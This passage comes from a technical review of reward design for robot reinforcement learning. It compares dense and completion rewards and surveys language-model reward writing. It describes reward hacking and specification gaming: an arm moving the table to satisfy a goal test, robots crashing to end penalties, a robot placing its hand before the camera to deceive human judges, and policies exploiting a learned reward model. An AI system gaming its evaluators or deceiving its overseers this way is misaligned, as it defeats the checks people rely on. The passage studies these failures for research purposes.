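Only the traffic tasks resemble robotics, and none involves an arm or a legged machine. Pan and colleagues introduced the flaws deliberately, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often real rewards fail. What counts as a failure also depends on their choice of true reward. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but made treatment more expensive, which was a failure only because the true reward was cost. Even so, the traffic result is a good reason to test a reward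 again after changing the network or the length of training.

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing each policy's actions with those of a trusted policy. On at least one of the five tasks, each detector scored below 60% on a measure where guessing scores 50%.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, assume that designers will make mistakes and change what the robot does with the reward. Their robot treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted. It assumes that she was more likely to write a given reward if that reward leads to good behaviour in the environment she had in mind:

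$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\right).$$

Here $\tilde w$ contains the written weights and $w^*$ the true ones. The vector $\tilde\phi$ describes the behaviour that the written reward produces in the training environment, for example how many squares of each terrain the robot crosses. A more reliable designer has a larger $\beta$. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward.

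Suppose a robot can cross a yard by a detour over 6 squares of dirt or a shortcut over 2 squares of dirt and 2 of grass. Each dirt square carries a penalty of 1. The designer writes a reward that gives each grass square a penalty of 3, so the robot takes the detour. The robot initially assigns equal probability to the true grass penalty being 3 or 1. For simplicity, assume that $\beta$ is 1 and that the designer could have written only one other reward, which leads to the shortcut.

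| True cost of grass | True value of the detour | True value of the shortcut | Chance that she writes the reward leading to the detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −6 | −8 | 88% |
| 1 | −6 | −4 | 12% |

After reading the reward, the robot is therefore 88% sure that grass costs 3.

Now suppose the robot will later work somewhere with lava. The designer never thought of lava, so the reward she wrote gives it a cost of 0, though the true cost might be 0 or 100. Neither route through the yard touches lava, so she was equally likely to write this reward whichever cost is true, and the robot still assigns each a probability of 50%. When it meets lava, it plans for the worst of the plausible rewards and goes around.

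In grid simulations, this robot avoided lava reliably when it had a simple indicator for each type of terrain. It did less well when the reward relied on a classifier that could mistake lava for the target. Planning for the worst also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that it ask the designer instead. The calculation requires solving a planning problem for many possible rewards, and it works only if one of those rewards is close to the true one. The original method considers only weighted sums of features. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) lets the true reward take other forms, provided the robot can still do the inference.

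The method suits faults like those in Hungry Thirsty that appeared only in the harder layouts, and Booth and colleagues cite their results as support for it. But it relies on the reward working in the training environment. If a reward makes a robot arm hover beside its target during training, the robot will treat hovering as evidence of what the designer wants. The method also assumes that designers' errors are random, but most of Booth and colleagues' participants shared a mistaken habit.

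### Rewards written by language models

Another response is to automate trial and error. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, gave the language model GPT-4 the source code of a simulated robot's environment and a description of the task. Their system then repeated four steps:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions as computer code.
2. A learning algorithm trains a policy on each one that runs.
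3. A separate *fitness function* scores the trained policies and picks the best.
4. GPT-4 receives the winning code, with a record of how each term and the fitness changed during training, and writes 16 new versions.

Each task takes up to 400 training runs, spread over five rounds from each of five fresh starts. The resulting rewards beat those written by the benchmarks' designers on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. Without the record of individual reward terms, the average score on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%.

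Later systems search more systematically. *R²E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the language model three roles: looking for new kinds of reward term, making cautious changes to the best reward so far, and combining two good rewards. The emphasis shifts from new ideas in early rounds to refinement in later ones. The system keeps the five best rewards from all rounds, whereas Eureka builds on the winner of the previous round even if an earlier reward was better.

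Chang and colleagues compared the systems on six tasks, using the same language model for each and a scale on which a sparse reward scores 0 and the human-written reward scores 1. Eureka averaged 1.46 and R²E 2.49. Much of the gain comes from a single task, opening a cabinet, where the human reward scored 0.12 on the task's own measure and R²E's scored 1.00. Without that task, Eureka averages 1.13 and R²E 1.36. The cabinet result suggests that expert designers can leave a lot of room for improvement, but it does not show whether their formula was wrong or just hard to learn from.

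As in Khandelwal and Gupta's tuning runs, total rewards under different formulas are not comparable, so both systems need a separate measure, often a completion signal. On the two-handed manipulation tasks in both projects, the measure is whether the robot succeeds, while other tasks use quantities such as forward speed. Both systems train policies on dense rewards and use the completion signal only to compare the trained policies and choose which dense reward to keep, so the signal's lack of guidance before the first success matters much less.

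The search therefore selects against errors only when they lower the success rate. Ma and colleagues showed this with a running humanoid. When they replaced the automatic feedback with a person's written comments, the resulting gait was slower but more stable, and most of 20 viewers preferred it to the one the fitness function had selected. The winning reward may also be overfit to the algorithm and settings, because Ma and colleagues used the same ones to test every candidate for a task.

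*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) criticises Eureka for being unable to define good performance by itself. Some newer systems automate part of that job. *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) describes CARD, in which a language model judges whether the robot's behaviour matches the objective. In *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026), an agent based on GPT-6 Astra builds the evaluator before it writes any rewards. The evaluation interface stays fixed during the search, so the agent cannot make a reward look better by changing the test. A person still has to check that the evaluator measures the right thing.

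### An experiment that would settle the point

A larger version of Booth and colleagues' study, using robots, could show whether careful design is enough to remove the errors. The organisers would choose perhaps ten tasks, such as inserting a plug or climbing stairs, and write down in advance what counts as good behaviour, including acceptable noise and force. They would then randomly assign experienced robot engineers to four groups. The first group would submit a first draft of the reward without testing it. The second would test and revise as usual for several weeks. The third would do the same but also apply Knox and colleagues' checks. The fourth would use an automated search with the same amount of computing.

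The organisers would use each final reward to train robots with several algorithms, including some with larger networks and longer runs than the engineers had used, in environments the engineers had not seen. Whenever a robot misbehaved, they would compare its return with that of a good demonstration to tell whether the reward was wrong or the algorithm had failed to optimise it.

If the defenders of dense costs are right, revised rewards should contain far fewer faulty formulas than first drafts, and the improvement should hold with stronger learners and in new environments. The critics' view implies that most of the improvement should disappear outside the conditions the engineers tested.

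## Which signal gives better behaviour under the same conditions

A completion signal might produce better or worse behaviour than a dense cost with none of these faults. A direct test is to train the same robot twice and change only the reward. This is hard to do because a completion signal often comes with a different rule for ending episodes or a different learning algorithm. Five studies come close to this test, and the better signal is not the same in all of them.

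### Arriving sooner

Vasan and colleagues trained their two-jointed reaching arm on the guiding, contact and minimum-time rewards. They kept the learning algorithm and its settings the same throughout, and did 30 runs per reward for each of two target sizes. The arm learned fastest with the guiding reward, which scores distance, and slowest with the minimum-time reward, which also produced the most variation in progress between runs.

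After training, the order reversed. The minimum-time arms reached the large target about three times as fast as the guiding-reward arms, and the small one about twice as fast. They also stayed in the target for longer, although they received no reward for staying. They had learned to arrive at near-zero velocity, which probably explains why they stayed longer.

Vasan and colleagues then scored the minimum-time arms with the guiding reward, a distance formula. These arms scored about as well as the arms trained on that reward when the target was large, and better when it was small. So on the small target the formula gave the better behaviour a higher return, but the arms trained on it failed to find that behaviour. By the test used earlier for unintended behaviour, the search failed and the formula was not at fault.

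The rule for ending episodes may explain part of the difference. A guiding-reward episode always lasts 1,000 steps, so an arm that arrives after 40 steps spends 96% of the episode resting in the target. A minimum-time episode ends on arrival, so the same arm could practise reaching 25 times in 1,000 steps. The contact reward is a useful check because it is sparse but also has 1,000-step episodes. When the arms were scored by the contact reward, those trained on it did as well as the guiding-reward arms or slightly better, but worse than the minimum-time arms. This suggests that the rule for ending episodes mattered at least as much as removing the distance term.

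On two real arms that learned from camera images, the minimum-time policies were only marginally faster. The guiding reward measured how much of the image the target filled, with more weight at the centre, and its episodes lasted 150 steps. Shorter episodes leave less time for resting, so the gain should be smaller if this explanation is right.

### Arriving on time

Speed is not always what a designer wants. Otto, Celik and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Black-Box Reinforcement Learning with Movement Primitives*, measured energy as well as precision. One of their tasks was to move the tip of a simulated five-jointed arm to a point. Their dense reward subtracts the distance to the goal $d_t$ and the squared size of the action $a_t$ on every step:

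$$r_t = -d_t - \lVert a_t\rVert^2.$$

The sparse reward keeps the action penalty on every step but counts the distance only on the last one, $T$, together with a penalty on the joint velocities $\dot q_T$:

$$r_T = -\lVert a_T\rVert^2 - 200\,d_T - 10\,\lVert \dot q_T\rVert^2.$$

In a second task, a simulated Franka arm pushed a box to a given position and orientation, again with the distance scored either throughout or only at the end. The researchers trained policies with many weights on the action penalty and compared those of similar precision. Policies trained with the sparse reward used about a tenth as much energy, measured as the sum of the squared actions, as those trained with the dense reward when pushing the box, and about a hundredth as much when reaching.

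With the dense reward, the arm loses points on every step away from the goal, so it rushes there and holds still. With the sparse reward, it only has to be there at the end, so it moves slowly and arrives shortly before the deadline. The extra time can greatly reduce the force needed. When a force moves a frictionless mass from rest to rest over a fixed distance, the smallest possible sum of squared forces is inversely proportional to the cube of the time allowed. Taking twice as long cuts it to an eighth, and 4.6 times as long to about a hundredth.

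The saving therefore comes from the deadline. A minimum-time cost is also sparse, but it would make the arm move quickly, just as the distance cost does, so this result is not evidence for completion signals in general.

The comparison's main weakness is that it changed the learning algorithm along with the reward. The low-energy policies came from a new algorithm that chooses the parameters of a whole movement at the start of each episode, while the policies trained on dense rewards came from PPO, which chooses an action at every step. With the sparse reward, PPO could not reach the goal consistently and did not learn to push the box at all. The new algorithm needs two to three times as much data as PPO with a dense reward. Its sparse reward also includes the final distance to the goal, so a near miss still scores better than a wild one. When the reward for position and orientation applied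 only if the box ended within 10 cm of its goal, the new algorithm solved the task only some of the time.

Otto and colleagues kept their own algorithm and changed only the reward on Meta-World, a set of 50 simulated manipulation tasks. Training on only the last step's reward gave a lower average success rate than using the benchmark's dense rewards. The sparse version still solved half of the tasks every time, but it did badly on those with intermediate goals, such as picking an object out of a bin.

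A jumping task shows more clearly how scoring every step can change what the robot learns. A one-legged robot had to jump as high as possible and land on a mark. When the reward counted height at every step, the robot hopped several times per episode, because each hop added to the total. With a reward that counted only the highest point of the episode, it gathered energy and jumped once, about 20 cm higher. The two rewards were again used with different learners, but the extra hops follow directly from adding up heights.

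### Going round obstacles

The usual dense reward in drone racing is progress, which measures how much closer the drone has come to the next gate since the previous step. *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio, 2025) compares it with a reward for passing gates and completing laps. Under this second reward, a drone receives 10 for passing a gate in the lead or 5 for passing it behind an opponent, and another 50 if it completes the lap first. It also receives small penalties for crashes and fast rotation.

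Pasumarti and colleagues call this reward sparse, but a drone can receive some of it at every gate. Each of their two tracks has six gate passes per lap, so a drone that leads throughout receives 60 for the gates and 50 for the lap. The experiment therefore compares a progress reward with a series of small completion signals, which are easier to learn from than a single signal at the end of a race.

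They first trained drones alone in simulation, with and without obstacles. The obstacles force a drone to move away from the next gate before it can reach it. Each policy then flew 50 runs of three laps:

| Track | Dense: lap time | Dense: runs completed | Sparse: lap time | Sparse: runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lemniscate (figure of eight) | 4.76 s | 100% | 5.29 s | 100% |
| Complex | 5.68 s | 98% | 6.42 s | 94% |
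| Lemniscate with obstacles | – | 0% | 5.72 s | 98% |
| Complex with obstacles | – | 0% | 10.08 s | 0% |

On open tracks, laps were 10 to 12% shorter with the dense reward. With obstacles, the dense-reward drones never completed a lap. Pasumarti and colleagues attribute this to the progress term, which makes a drone lose reward as soon as it turns away from a gate. As with the robot behind the fence, discounting keeps the drone from regaining all of that reward.

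Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AirDreamer*, give a similar reason why drones rewarded only for progress towards the goal don't make detours. Their own reward gives 10 points per metre of progress and 100 for reaching the goal. A real drone trained with it escaped from a C-shaped obstacle by first flying 3 metres away from its goal. Moving away loses about 30 points, much less than the 100 for reaching the goal. Liu and colleagues did not train a drone on progress alone, so the flight doesn't test their explanation. It does show that a progress term need not prevent detours if the completion reward is large enough.

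Removing the progress term leaves a drone free to fly around obstacles but does not guarantee that it will learn to do so reliably. On the complex track with obstacles, the sparse-reward drone completed a few slow laps but never three in a row.

Competition changed the result. Pasumarti and colleagues trained two drones against each other on the sparse reward, then raced the better one against the other policies, with 50 simulated races per pairing:

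- Against the dense-reward drone that had trained alone, it won all 50 races on the open lemniscate track and 42 on the open complex track.
- Against the sparse-reward drone that had trained alone, it won 62% of races on the open lemniscate track.
- Against a drone that had trained in competition on progress plus a reward for overtaking, it won 66% on the same track.

Its average win rate over all opponents and tracks was 91%. Adding competition to the dense reward did not help, and drones trained this way still failed when there were obstacles.

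The sparse reward does little to encourage speed when a drone flies alone, because the drone gets the same reward for a gate however long it takes to reach it, apart from discounting and the limited length of the episode. With an opponent, the slower drone gets half as much for each gate and no lap bonus. Consistent with this, the trained drone reached 9.9 metres per second on the complex track against an active opponent, but only 8.7 once the opponent had crashed and the lead was safe. Competition therefore changed how strongly the reward encouraged speed, as well as the drone's experience.

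The real flights are encouraging but few, with three races per pairing. On the lemniscate track, the competitively trained drone beat the dense-reward drone in direct races. Both had the same average win rate, though, because the competitively trained drone drew all three races against the dense competitive drone, which flew so oddly and badly that it led the better drone to crash. On the complex track, the competitively trained drone won two of three races against the dense-reward drone, and the third ended in a collision. If the two were evenly matched, it would still win both decided races a quarter of the time. It was also the only drone to complete the real lemniscate track with obstacles, which is more informative than the race results. Its average speed differed from the simulation by 0.43 metres per second, compared with 0.76 for the dense-reward drone.

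### Learning twenty tasks at once

*AlphaNIST* (Zhang, Akinola and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest difference between the two kinds of reward. The team trained a single policy to control a simulated Franka arm on all 20 tasks of a standard assembly board, which include inserting pegs and electrical connectors, meshing gears and threading nuts. The policy receives the state of the arm and sets of points on the surfaces of the robot, the part and the place where the part belongs, but no task label.

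The episodes begin from OmniReset's kinds of starting state, and success-guided sampling favours the starts from which the arm sometimes succeeds. The reward is

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{success}} - c\left(\lVert a_t\rVert^2 + \lVert \dot q_t\rVert^2 + \lVert \tau_t\rVert^2\right).$$

The success term is 1 when the part comes within 1 mm of its final pose, which ends the episode, and 0 otherwise. The rest of the reward penalises large actions $a_t$, high joint velocities $\dot q_t$ and high torques $\tau_t$. So the reward is not strictly binary, but it contains no information about the progress of the assembly. The dense version adds two terms, each weighted 0.01, for how close the gripper is to the centre of the part and how well the part's orientation matches its final orientation.

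With about 64,000 simulated copies of the robot, the success rates were:

| Training | Binary reward | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|
| One policy for all 20 tasks | 98.2% | 17.8% |
| A separate policy for each task, average | 81.4% | 78.3% |

At the largest scale, about 256,000 copies, the shared policy succeeded in 97.4% of attempts with the binary reward and 77.4% with the dense one. When the researchers drew starting states uniformly instead of favouring the useful ones, the success rates fell to 84.3% and 34.3%.

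Separate policies had similar average success rates with the two rewards, but the results were spread differently across tasks. With the binary reward, three tasks with very small parts almost never succeeded from random starts, because the arm could not pick the parts up reliably. If those three contributed nothing to the average, the other 17 must have averaged about 96%. With the dense reward, every task had a success rate between 45% and 93.6%. Guidance towards the part therefore raised success rates on the three tasks where the binary reward failed, but probably lowered them slightly on the rest.

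Joint training solved the same three tasks without any guidance. Presumably the arm learned to grasp and align larger parts first, then used those skills on the small ones. Joint training also took only 410 GPU hours, compared with 16,100 for the 20 separate policies.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that joint training went badly with the dense reward because its terms favour different partial solutions for different shapes. Pegs show how this could happen. An arm that holds a peg by the middle cannot push it all the way in, so the policy trained with the binary reward learned to drop the peg and pick it up again near one end. The dense reward increases with closeness to the peg's centre, so it slightly favours the grip that doesn't work. The same term does little harm with a nut, which is small and compact.

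The binary reward also worked for longer sequences. Zhang and colleagues trained more policies on episodes with several parts, giving a reward only when every part was in place. The success rate fell gradually from 99% with one part to 84% with ten. In one episode, the arm moved a distant USB connector closer, assembled a rod, then went back to insert the connector. The team did not test the dense reward on these sequences.

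All of these results come from simulation. The researchers matched the speed and torque limits to the real arm, but a real camera would supply less accurate points than the simulator does. They repeated the final tests with five random seeds, which measures variation between tests but not between training runs.

### How much practice the robot gets

Vasan and colleagues offer a way to check before training whether a robot will succeed often enough to learn from a completion signal. They let the robot move at random for 20,000 steps, count how often it reaches the goal, and consider an average of ten hits enough. At that rate, a memory of the last 100,000 steps contains about 50 hits, and roughly one training batch in eight includes one.

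The designer can raise the count by changing the time limit. A short limit may cut off attempts that would have succeeded, while a long one can leave the robot stuck somewhere unhelpful. Changing the limit does not alter a minimum-time task, because a timeout does not end the episode.

Vasan and colleagues applied the rule to four real robots that learned from camera images:

| Robot | Task | Time limit | Hits in 20,000 random steps | Training steps |
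|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franka arm | Bring the wrist camera close to a bean bag | 3 s, 6 s or 30 s | 12.6, 13.0 or 7.8 | 60,000 |
| UR5 arm | Move the fingertip to a red target on a screen | 6 s | 14.4 | 100,000 |
| Create mobile robot | Drive to a green sticky note | 15 s | 18.8 | 100,000 |
| Vector mobile robot | Drive to its charger | 30 s | 11 | 160,000 |

All four robots learned their tasks over five runs each, and the slowest needed about four and a half hours of movement. Each robot could pass the threshold with a suitable time limit, so these runs do not show what happens below it. In simulation, settings with fewer hits led to worse learning. Many useful tasks, such as threading a nut, would fail the check because an arm moving at random for a quarter of an hour will not complete them even once.

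In *Support2Sim*, Chopra, Prabhu and colleagues (2026) compared sparse and dense rewards when practice was scarce. They trained a Franka arm to move a banana, a marker or a box in four simulated scenes that their system had built from photographs. The two versions of each task differed only in the reward. The dense reward rose in stages as the arm approached, grasped, lifted, carried and released the object. The sparse reward was 1 if the task was complete on the final step and 0 otherwise. In both versions, 40% of the training episodes started partway through the task.

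After 3 million steps, neither version completed a task in any of its 512 test attempts. The dense-reward arm learned to reach the object in all four tasks, and in the final test it lifted the banana in 119 of 128 attempts. The sparse-reward arm never reached an object from the ordinary starting positions. With this training budget, the dense reward is the better start, though lifting the banana doesn't prove that the arm would have gone on to complete the task.

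The main weakness is the budget itself. With 64,000 copies, AlphaNIST collects about 2 million steps before each update of the policy, and it makes 25,000 updates. Its results at different scales show how much this matters:

| Simulated copies | Total steps | Binary reward | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.8 billion | 38.6% | about 12% |
| 4,000 | 3 billion | 78.9% | about 12% |
| 256,000 | 200 billion | 97.4% | 77.4% |

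Even the smallest of these runs had more than 250 times as much practice as Chopra and colleagues' arm. The binary reward was ahead at every scale, so scale alone doesn't explain its lead. The dense reward was still improving quickly at the largest scale, which leaves open whether it would catch up with more practice.

### Whether the dense rewards had a fair chance

Together, these experiments favour dense rewards when practice is short and the direct route works. They favour completion signals when the robot succeeds often enough to learn from them and has to make detours or learn many tasks. The evidence on detours and on learning many tasks is thin, coming mostly from one study each, with one dense formula in each case.

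The quality of that formula could account for much of the difference. Pasumarti and colleagues say they tuned all their baselines carefully, but Zhang and colleagues did not tune theirs for the 20 tasks. Zhang and colleagues set the dense terms' weights to 0.01 and say this matches OmniReset, although Yin and colleagues' published formula for OmniReset uses 0.1.

The dense terms may also reward the arm for lingering. If each term can reach 1, as the closeness terms in OmniReset can, an arm that holds a part near its centre and in the right orientation earns up to 0.02 per step without assembling anything. At 25 steps per second, it can earn as much from two seconds of holding as from finishing. Given enough time, waiting earns more reward than finishing immediately with any discount factor above 0.98. A perfect learner would wait and finish at the last moment, which still counts as a success,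 but an ordinary one may get little practice at finishing. The separate policies had the same incentive and still averaged 78.3%, so lingering cannot fully explain the shared policy's 17.8%.

Rerunning that experiment with better dense rewards would help settle the matter. One version would convert the same two terms to potential-based shaping, so that waiting no longer earns any reward. Another would keep the original terms but continue the episode after success, with a reward of 1 for every step the part stays in place. In a third, engineers who favour dense rewards would tune the formula on ten of the tasks, and the organisers would test it on the other ten. At about 410 processor-hours each, ten runs would take a quarter of the processor time that the 20 separate policies took, so it would be feasible to repeat each version with several random seeds.

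If the first two versions came close to 98%, the fault would lie in how the original reward scored progress, and guidance itself would be harmless. If only the tuned version did, the remaining question would be whether the tuning is worth an engineer's time. If all three stayed far behind, step-by-step guidance would be an obstacle to learning many tasks at once. The organisers should then run the best policies from each version on a physical arm and measure force, energy and time as well as success, because Otto and colleagues' arms were equally precise but differed a hundredfold in energy use.

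## Whether a completion signal can be exploited too

A completion signal gives no reward for driving in circles or hovering beside a target, so it removes two of the bad incentives that dense costs can create. But it still depends on a test of whether the task is complete, and a robot can pass that test without doing what the designer intended. In a simulator, the test is usually a line of code that reads exact positions. On a real robot, a person or a trained model often has to judge success from camera images, which adds a second source of error.

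### The arm that moved the table

*Specification Gaming Examples*, a list linked to DeepMind's 2020 review of reward hacking, describes an arm that had to slide a block to a target position on a table. It got the block there by moving the table. The list cites a 2018 GitHub report about a simulated task called FetchPush as its source. The entry gives the learning method, HER, but not the reward.

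The reward was almost certainly sparse. According to the Farama Foundation's *Push*, the documentation for a later version of the task, the default reward is −1 on every step until the block is within 5 cm of the target, and 0 while it is there. The distance reward is in a separate version, FetchPushDense, and the GitHub report concerns plain FetchPush. OpenAI's *Ingredients for robotics research* also announced the Fetch tasks with an implementation of HER, which Andrychowicz and colleagues had found worked with sparse rewards but failed with distance rewards.

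The goal test compares the block's coordinates with the target's, both measured relative to the room. It does not include the table's position, presumably because the designers assumed the table would stay still. When the table slides, the block slides with it and the test is satisfied. A distance reward makes the same comparison and would have rewarded the same trick, so the fault lies in the comparison rather than in the sparsity of the reward.

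A designer can fix the test by measuring the block's position relative to the table, or by counting an attempt as a failure if the table moves. Both fixes are easy once someone has seen the arm move the table, but neither covers other things the test omits, such as whether the arm knocks over a glass on the way. If the designer cares about anything the goal test leaves out, the completion signal is only a proxy in Skalse and colleagues' sense. For example, the noisy hiking controller would have passed a test for reaching the top of the stairs.

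The list does not include how often the arm moved the table, so the case shows that a goal test can fail this way but not that such failures are common.

### Crashing to stop the charge

A minimum-time cost penalizes the robot for every step until the episode ends, and the robot may be able to end the episode without finishing the task.

Suppose the robot receives −1 per step, and a crash ends the episode with a penalty of 20. If it finishes at step 30, it scores −30. If it drives into a wall at step 5, it scores −5 − 20 = −25, so a perfect learner crashes on purpose. In general, crashing at step $k$ with a penalty $P$ beats finishing at step $N$ whenever

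$$k + P < N.$$

If a robot can crash at step 5, a crash penalty above 25 is enough to deter one that can finish the task in 30 steps. But a beginner that needs 300 steps still gains by crashing unless the penalty exceeds 295. A penalty that suits a trained robot can therefore teach an untrained one to crash, and it may never get enough practice to learn the task.

Discounting limits how large the crash penalty has to be. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of 1 per step adds up to 100 even if it continues forever, so a crash penalty of 100 makes crashing as bad as never finishing. If the crash penalty is much larger, though, the robot may do best to stand still. With a crash penalty of 1,000, the discounted total is about 956 for crashing at step 5, 26 for finishing at step 30, and 100 for standing still forever, so trying is worse than standing still if more than 8% of attempts end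 in a crash.

The designer can also change the rules, with these results when there is no discount:

| Rule | Finish at step 30 | Crash at step 5 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 per step, crash penalty of 20 | −30 | −25 |
| −1 per step, crash penalty of 100 | −30 | −105 |
| −1 per step, with a reset after a crash | −30 | −55 |
| 1 for success and 0 otherwise | 1 | 0 |

In the third row, a crash takes 5 steps and adds a reset penalty of 20, after which the robot still has to complete the task in another 30 steps. Vasan and colleagues treat time limits this way, and the same rule would cover crashes. The Fetch task has a simpler safeguard, since its episodes always last 50 steps and the arm cannot reduce its total penalty by ending one early.

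The single reward for success in the last row doesn't encourage crashing, but it also doesn't discourage a robot that is about to fail from crashing, because running out of time and breaking the gripper both score 0.

Many working systems therefore add constraints or penalties to the completion signal. SAVED rejects plans that are too likely to enter forbidden states, AlphaNIST subtracts a penalty for large actions, speeds and torques, and RECAP applies a large penalty for a failed episode. Somebody then has to define the forbidden states and choose the weights, which is some of the work that a completion signal was supposed to save. If the penalty on large actions is too heavy, the best policy can be to do nothing, as can happen with a walking robot.

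The added terms are still less risky than a progress reward because they only take reward away, so a robot cannot build up a high score by collecting them repeatedly. But they protect only against problems the designer foresaw, so the robot may still move the table if she didn't think to forbid it.

### A hand in front of the camera

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to deceive its human judges instead. It put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping.

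The project did not use a completion signal. In the method that Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, describe, a person watches pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A network $\hat r$ then learns to assign rewards that predict these choices:

$$P(\text{clip 1 is better}) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}},$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the sums of $\hat r$ over the two clips. If the sums are 2 and 1, for example, the network predicts that the person will choose the first clip 73% of the time. The robot trains on these rewards while new clips of its behaviour go back to the person for comparison.

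Anyone who labels success from video faces the same difficulty, because in a flat image a hand in front of an object can look like a hand around it. If the labeler cannot tell the two apart, a network trained on those labels learns to reward both equally, and the robot gets no extra reward for learning the real grasp, which is harder.

More comparisons from the same camera would have repeated the mistake. OpenAI instead added thick white lines to the scene so that the evaluators could judge depth. DeepMind lists another way a learned reward can go wrong, in which the person judges correctly but the network generalises badly. Extra feedback does help in that case.

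### Classifiers that learn from the robot's attempts

A *success classifier*, such as HIL-SERL's success detector, replaces the person with a trained network. The reward can be the network's estimated probability of success.

*Specification Gaming Examples* includes a case from Avi Singh's 2019 work in which a robot exploited a completion signal. The robot had to push a green object onto a red marker, and a classifier judged success from images. The classifier gave a success probability of 1.0 although the object was not on the marker, because the arm had moved in a peculiar way unlike any of the classifier's negative examples. A classifier is reliable only on images similar to its training data, and reinforcement learning trains the robot to produce whatever images score highest, including unfamiliar ones.

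Even a small error rate can matter when successes are rare. Suppose a classifier wrongly accepts 1 in 1,000 unfinished scenes, and each failed attempt contains 100 such scenes. If the errors are independent, about 9.5% of failed attempts earn a reward. A robot that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts would then receive about 95 false rewards for each real one. Real errors tend to cluster in similar scenes, so these figures only illustrate the scale. A robot that succeeds more often receives fewer false rewards for each real one, which may be why HIL-SERL, which used demonstrations and human corrections, worked well despite imperfect detectors.

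In 2018, Justin Fu and colleagues proposed to keep training the classifier while the robot learns. The designer's images of success serve as positive examples, and the states that the robot visits serve as negative ones. With equal numbers of each, the best possible classifier gives a state the score

$$\frac{g}{g+q},$$

where $g$ is how often the state occurs among the goal images and $q$ is how often the robot visits it. The peculiar arm position never occurs among the goal images, so its score falls to 0 once the robot starts using it. A real success occurs in both groups. If the robot reaches it as often as the goal images show it, the score is 0.5, which still beats the false success.

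This method also labels the robot's real successes as failures, which weakens the signal as the robot improves. In 2019, Singh and colleagues addressed this by asking a person about some of the states that the classifier scored highest and training the classifier on the answers. Both approaches require goal images for each task. Large reward models such as Robometer and RoboReward are supposed to avoid this requirement by learning from many tasks in advance, but they usually stay fixed while the robot trains, so nothing corrects them when the robot finds a mistake in them.

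### Opening the wrong drawer

Luo, Xu and colleagues (a different team from the one behind HIL-SERL) tested what happens when a robot trains on such a model in *CRITICHACK* (2026). A simulated arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer was already partly open. The researchers counted a *wrong-object failure* if the arm failed the task and pulled the upper drawer out more than 20 mm further.

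Each run started with a policy trained on demonstrations and continued its training with reinforcement learning for 5,040 attempts. In five runs, the only reward was the probability that the task was complete at the end of the attempt, which Robometer estimated from eight video frames and the instruction. Another five runs used the true opening of the middle drawer, taken exactly from the simulator. This reward was graded, so a half-open drawer earned half as much as a fully open one, but the robot received it only once, at the end of an attempt.

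Training with Robometer raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer openings by 10.9. Training with the true signal raised success by 13.9 points and changed wrong-drawer openings by 1.6, well within the margin of error. Every Robometer run increased wrong-drawer openings by at least 9.2 points, and no run with the true signal increased them by more than 4.1. The two sets of runs differed only in the reward, so the reward caused the extra wrong-drawer openings.

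Luo and colleagues then ran the policies on a real Franka arm without further training. They tested three policies per reward, for a total of 120 trials each, and compared them with 120 trials of the starting policy:

| Training reward | Simulation: success | Simulation: wrong drawer | Real arm: success | Real arm: wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
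| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| True completion | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

On the real arm, the policies trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer more often than the right one. The 14.2-point gap between the two rewards has a 95% interval from about 4 to 25 points, so its direction is fairly certain but its size is not. There were too few trials to tell whether the two success rates differ.

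Other rewards have the same fault as Robometer's success score. Training on RoboReward raised success by 5.9 points and wrong-drawer openings by 11.6. The published recipe that Robometer's developers recommend for training robots produced similar increases of 5.7 and 11.1 points.

That recipe also brings back the problem that the robot can stop the penalty by ending the episode. The penalty at each step is 1 minus Robometer's estimate of the robot's progress, and the episode ends when the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. Luo and colleagues applied this test to 4,464 recorded attempts from a related experiment. It accepted 89% of the wrong-drawer failures, on average at step 236, but only 73% of the real successes, on average at step 295. With a flat penalty of 1 per step, opening the wrong drawer would therefore reduce the total penalty by about 59. A false success stops the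 per-step penalty, as the deliberate crash does, but adds no penalty of its own.

### Why an accurate model can teach the wrong thing

Developers usually check a reward model by measuring how well it separates successes from failures. They may then watch whether the robot's success rate rises during training. Robometer passed both checks.

A common measure of accuracy is the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer achieved 0.850, where guessing gives 0.5. But most of those failures were easy to recognise, because the arm had achieved little. When Luo and colleagues split the failures into two groups, the chance was 0.914 for the ordinary failures and 0.539 for wrong-drawer openings. Wrong-drawer openings made up only 17% of the failures, so they barely affected the average:

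$$0.17 \times 0.539 + 0.83 \times 0.914 \approx 0.850.$$

Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-drawer opening above every success, the overall figure would still have been about 0.76.

The researchers also scored the same videos with different instructions. When the instruction was to pick up a cup, the scores fell almost to zero. When the instruction was to open the top drawer, attempts that opened the middle drawer still scored higher than those that opened the top one. Robometer could evidently recognise the kind of task but not which drawer the instruction named.

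Watching the success rate did not help either, because it rose steadily while training also turned ordinary failures into wrong-drawer openings. In a second set of runs from a different starting policy, 302 ordinary failures became successes and 189 became wrong-drawer openings.

### Predicting the failure before training

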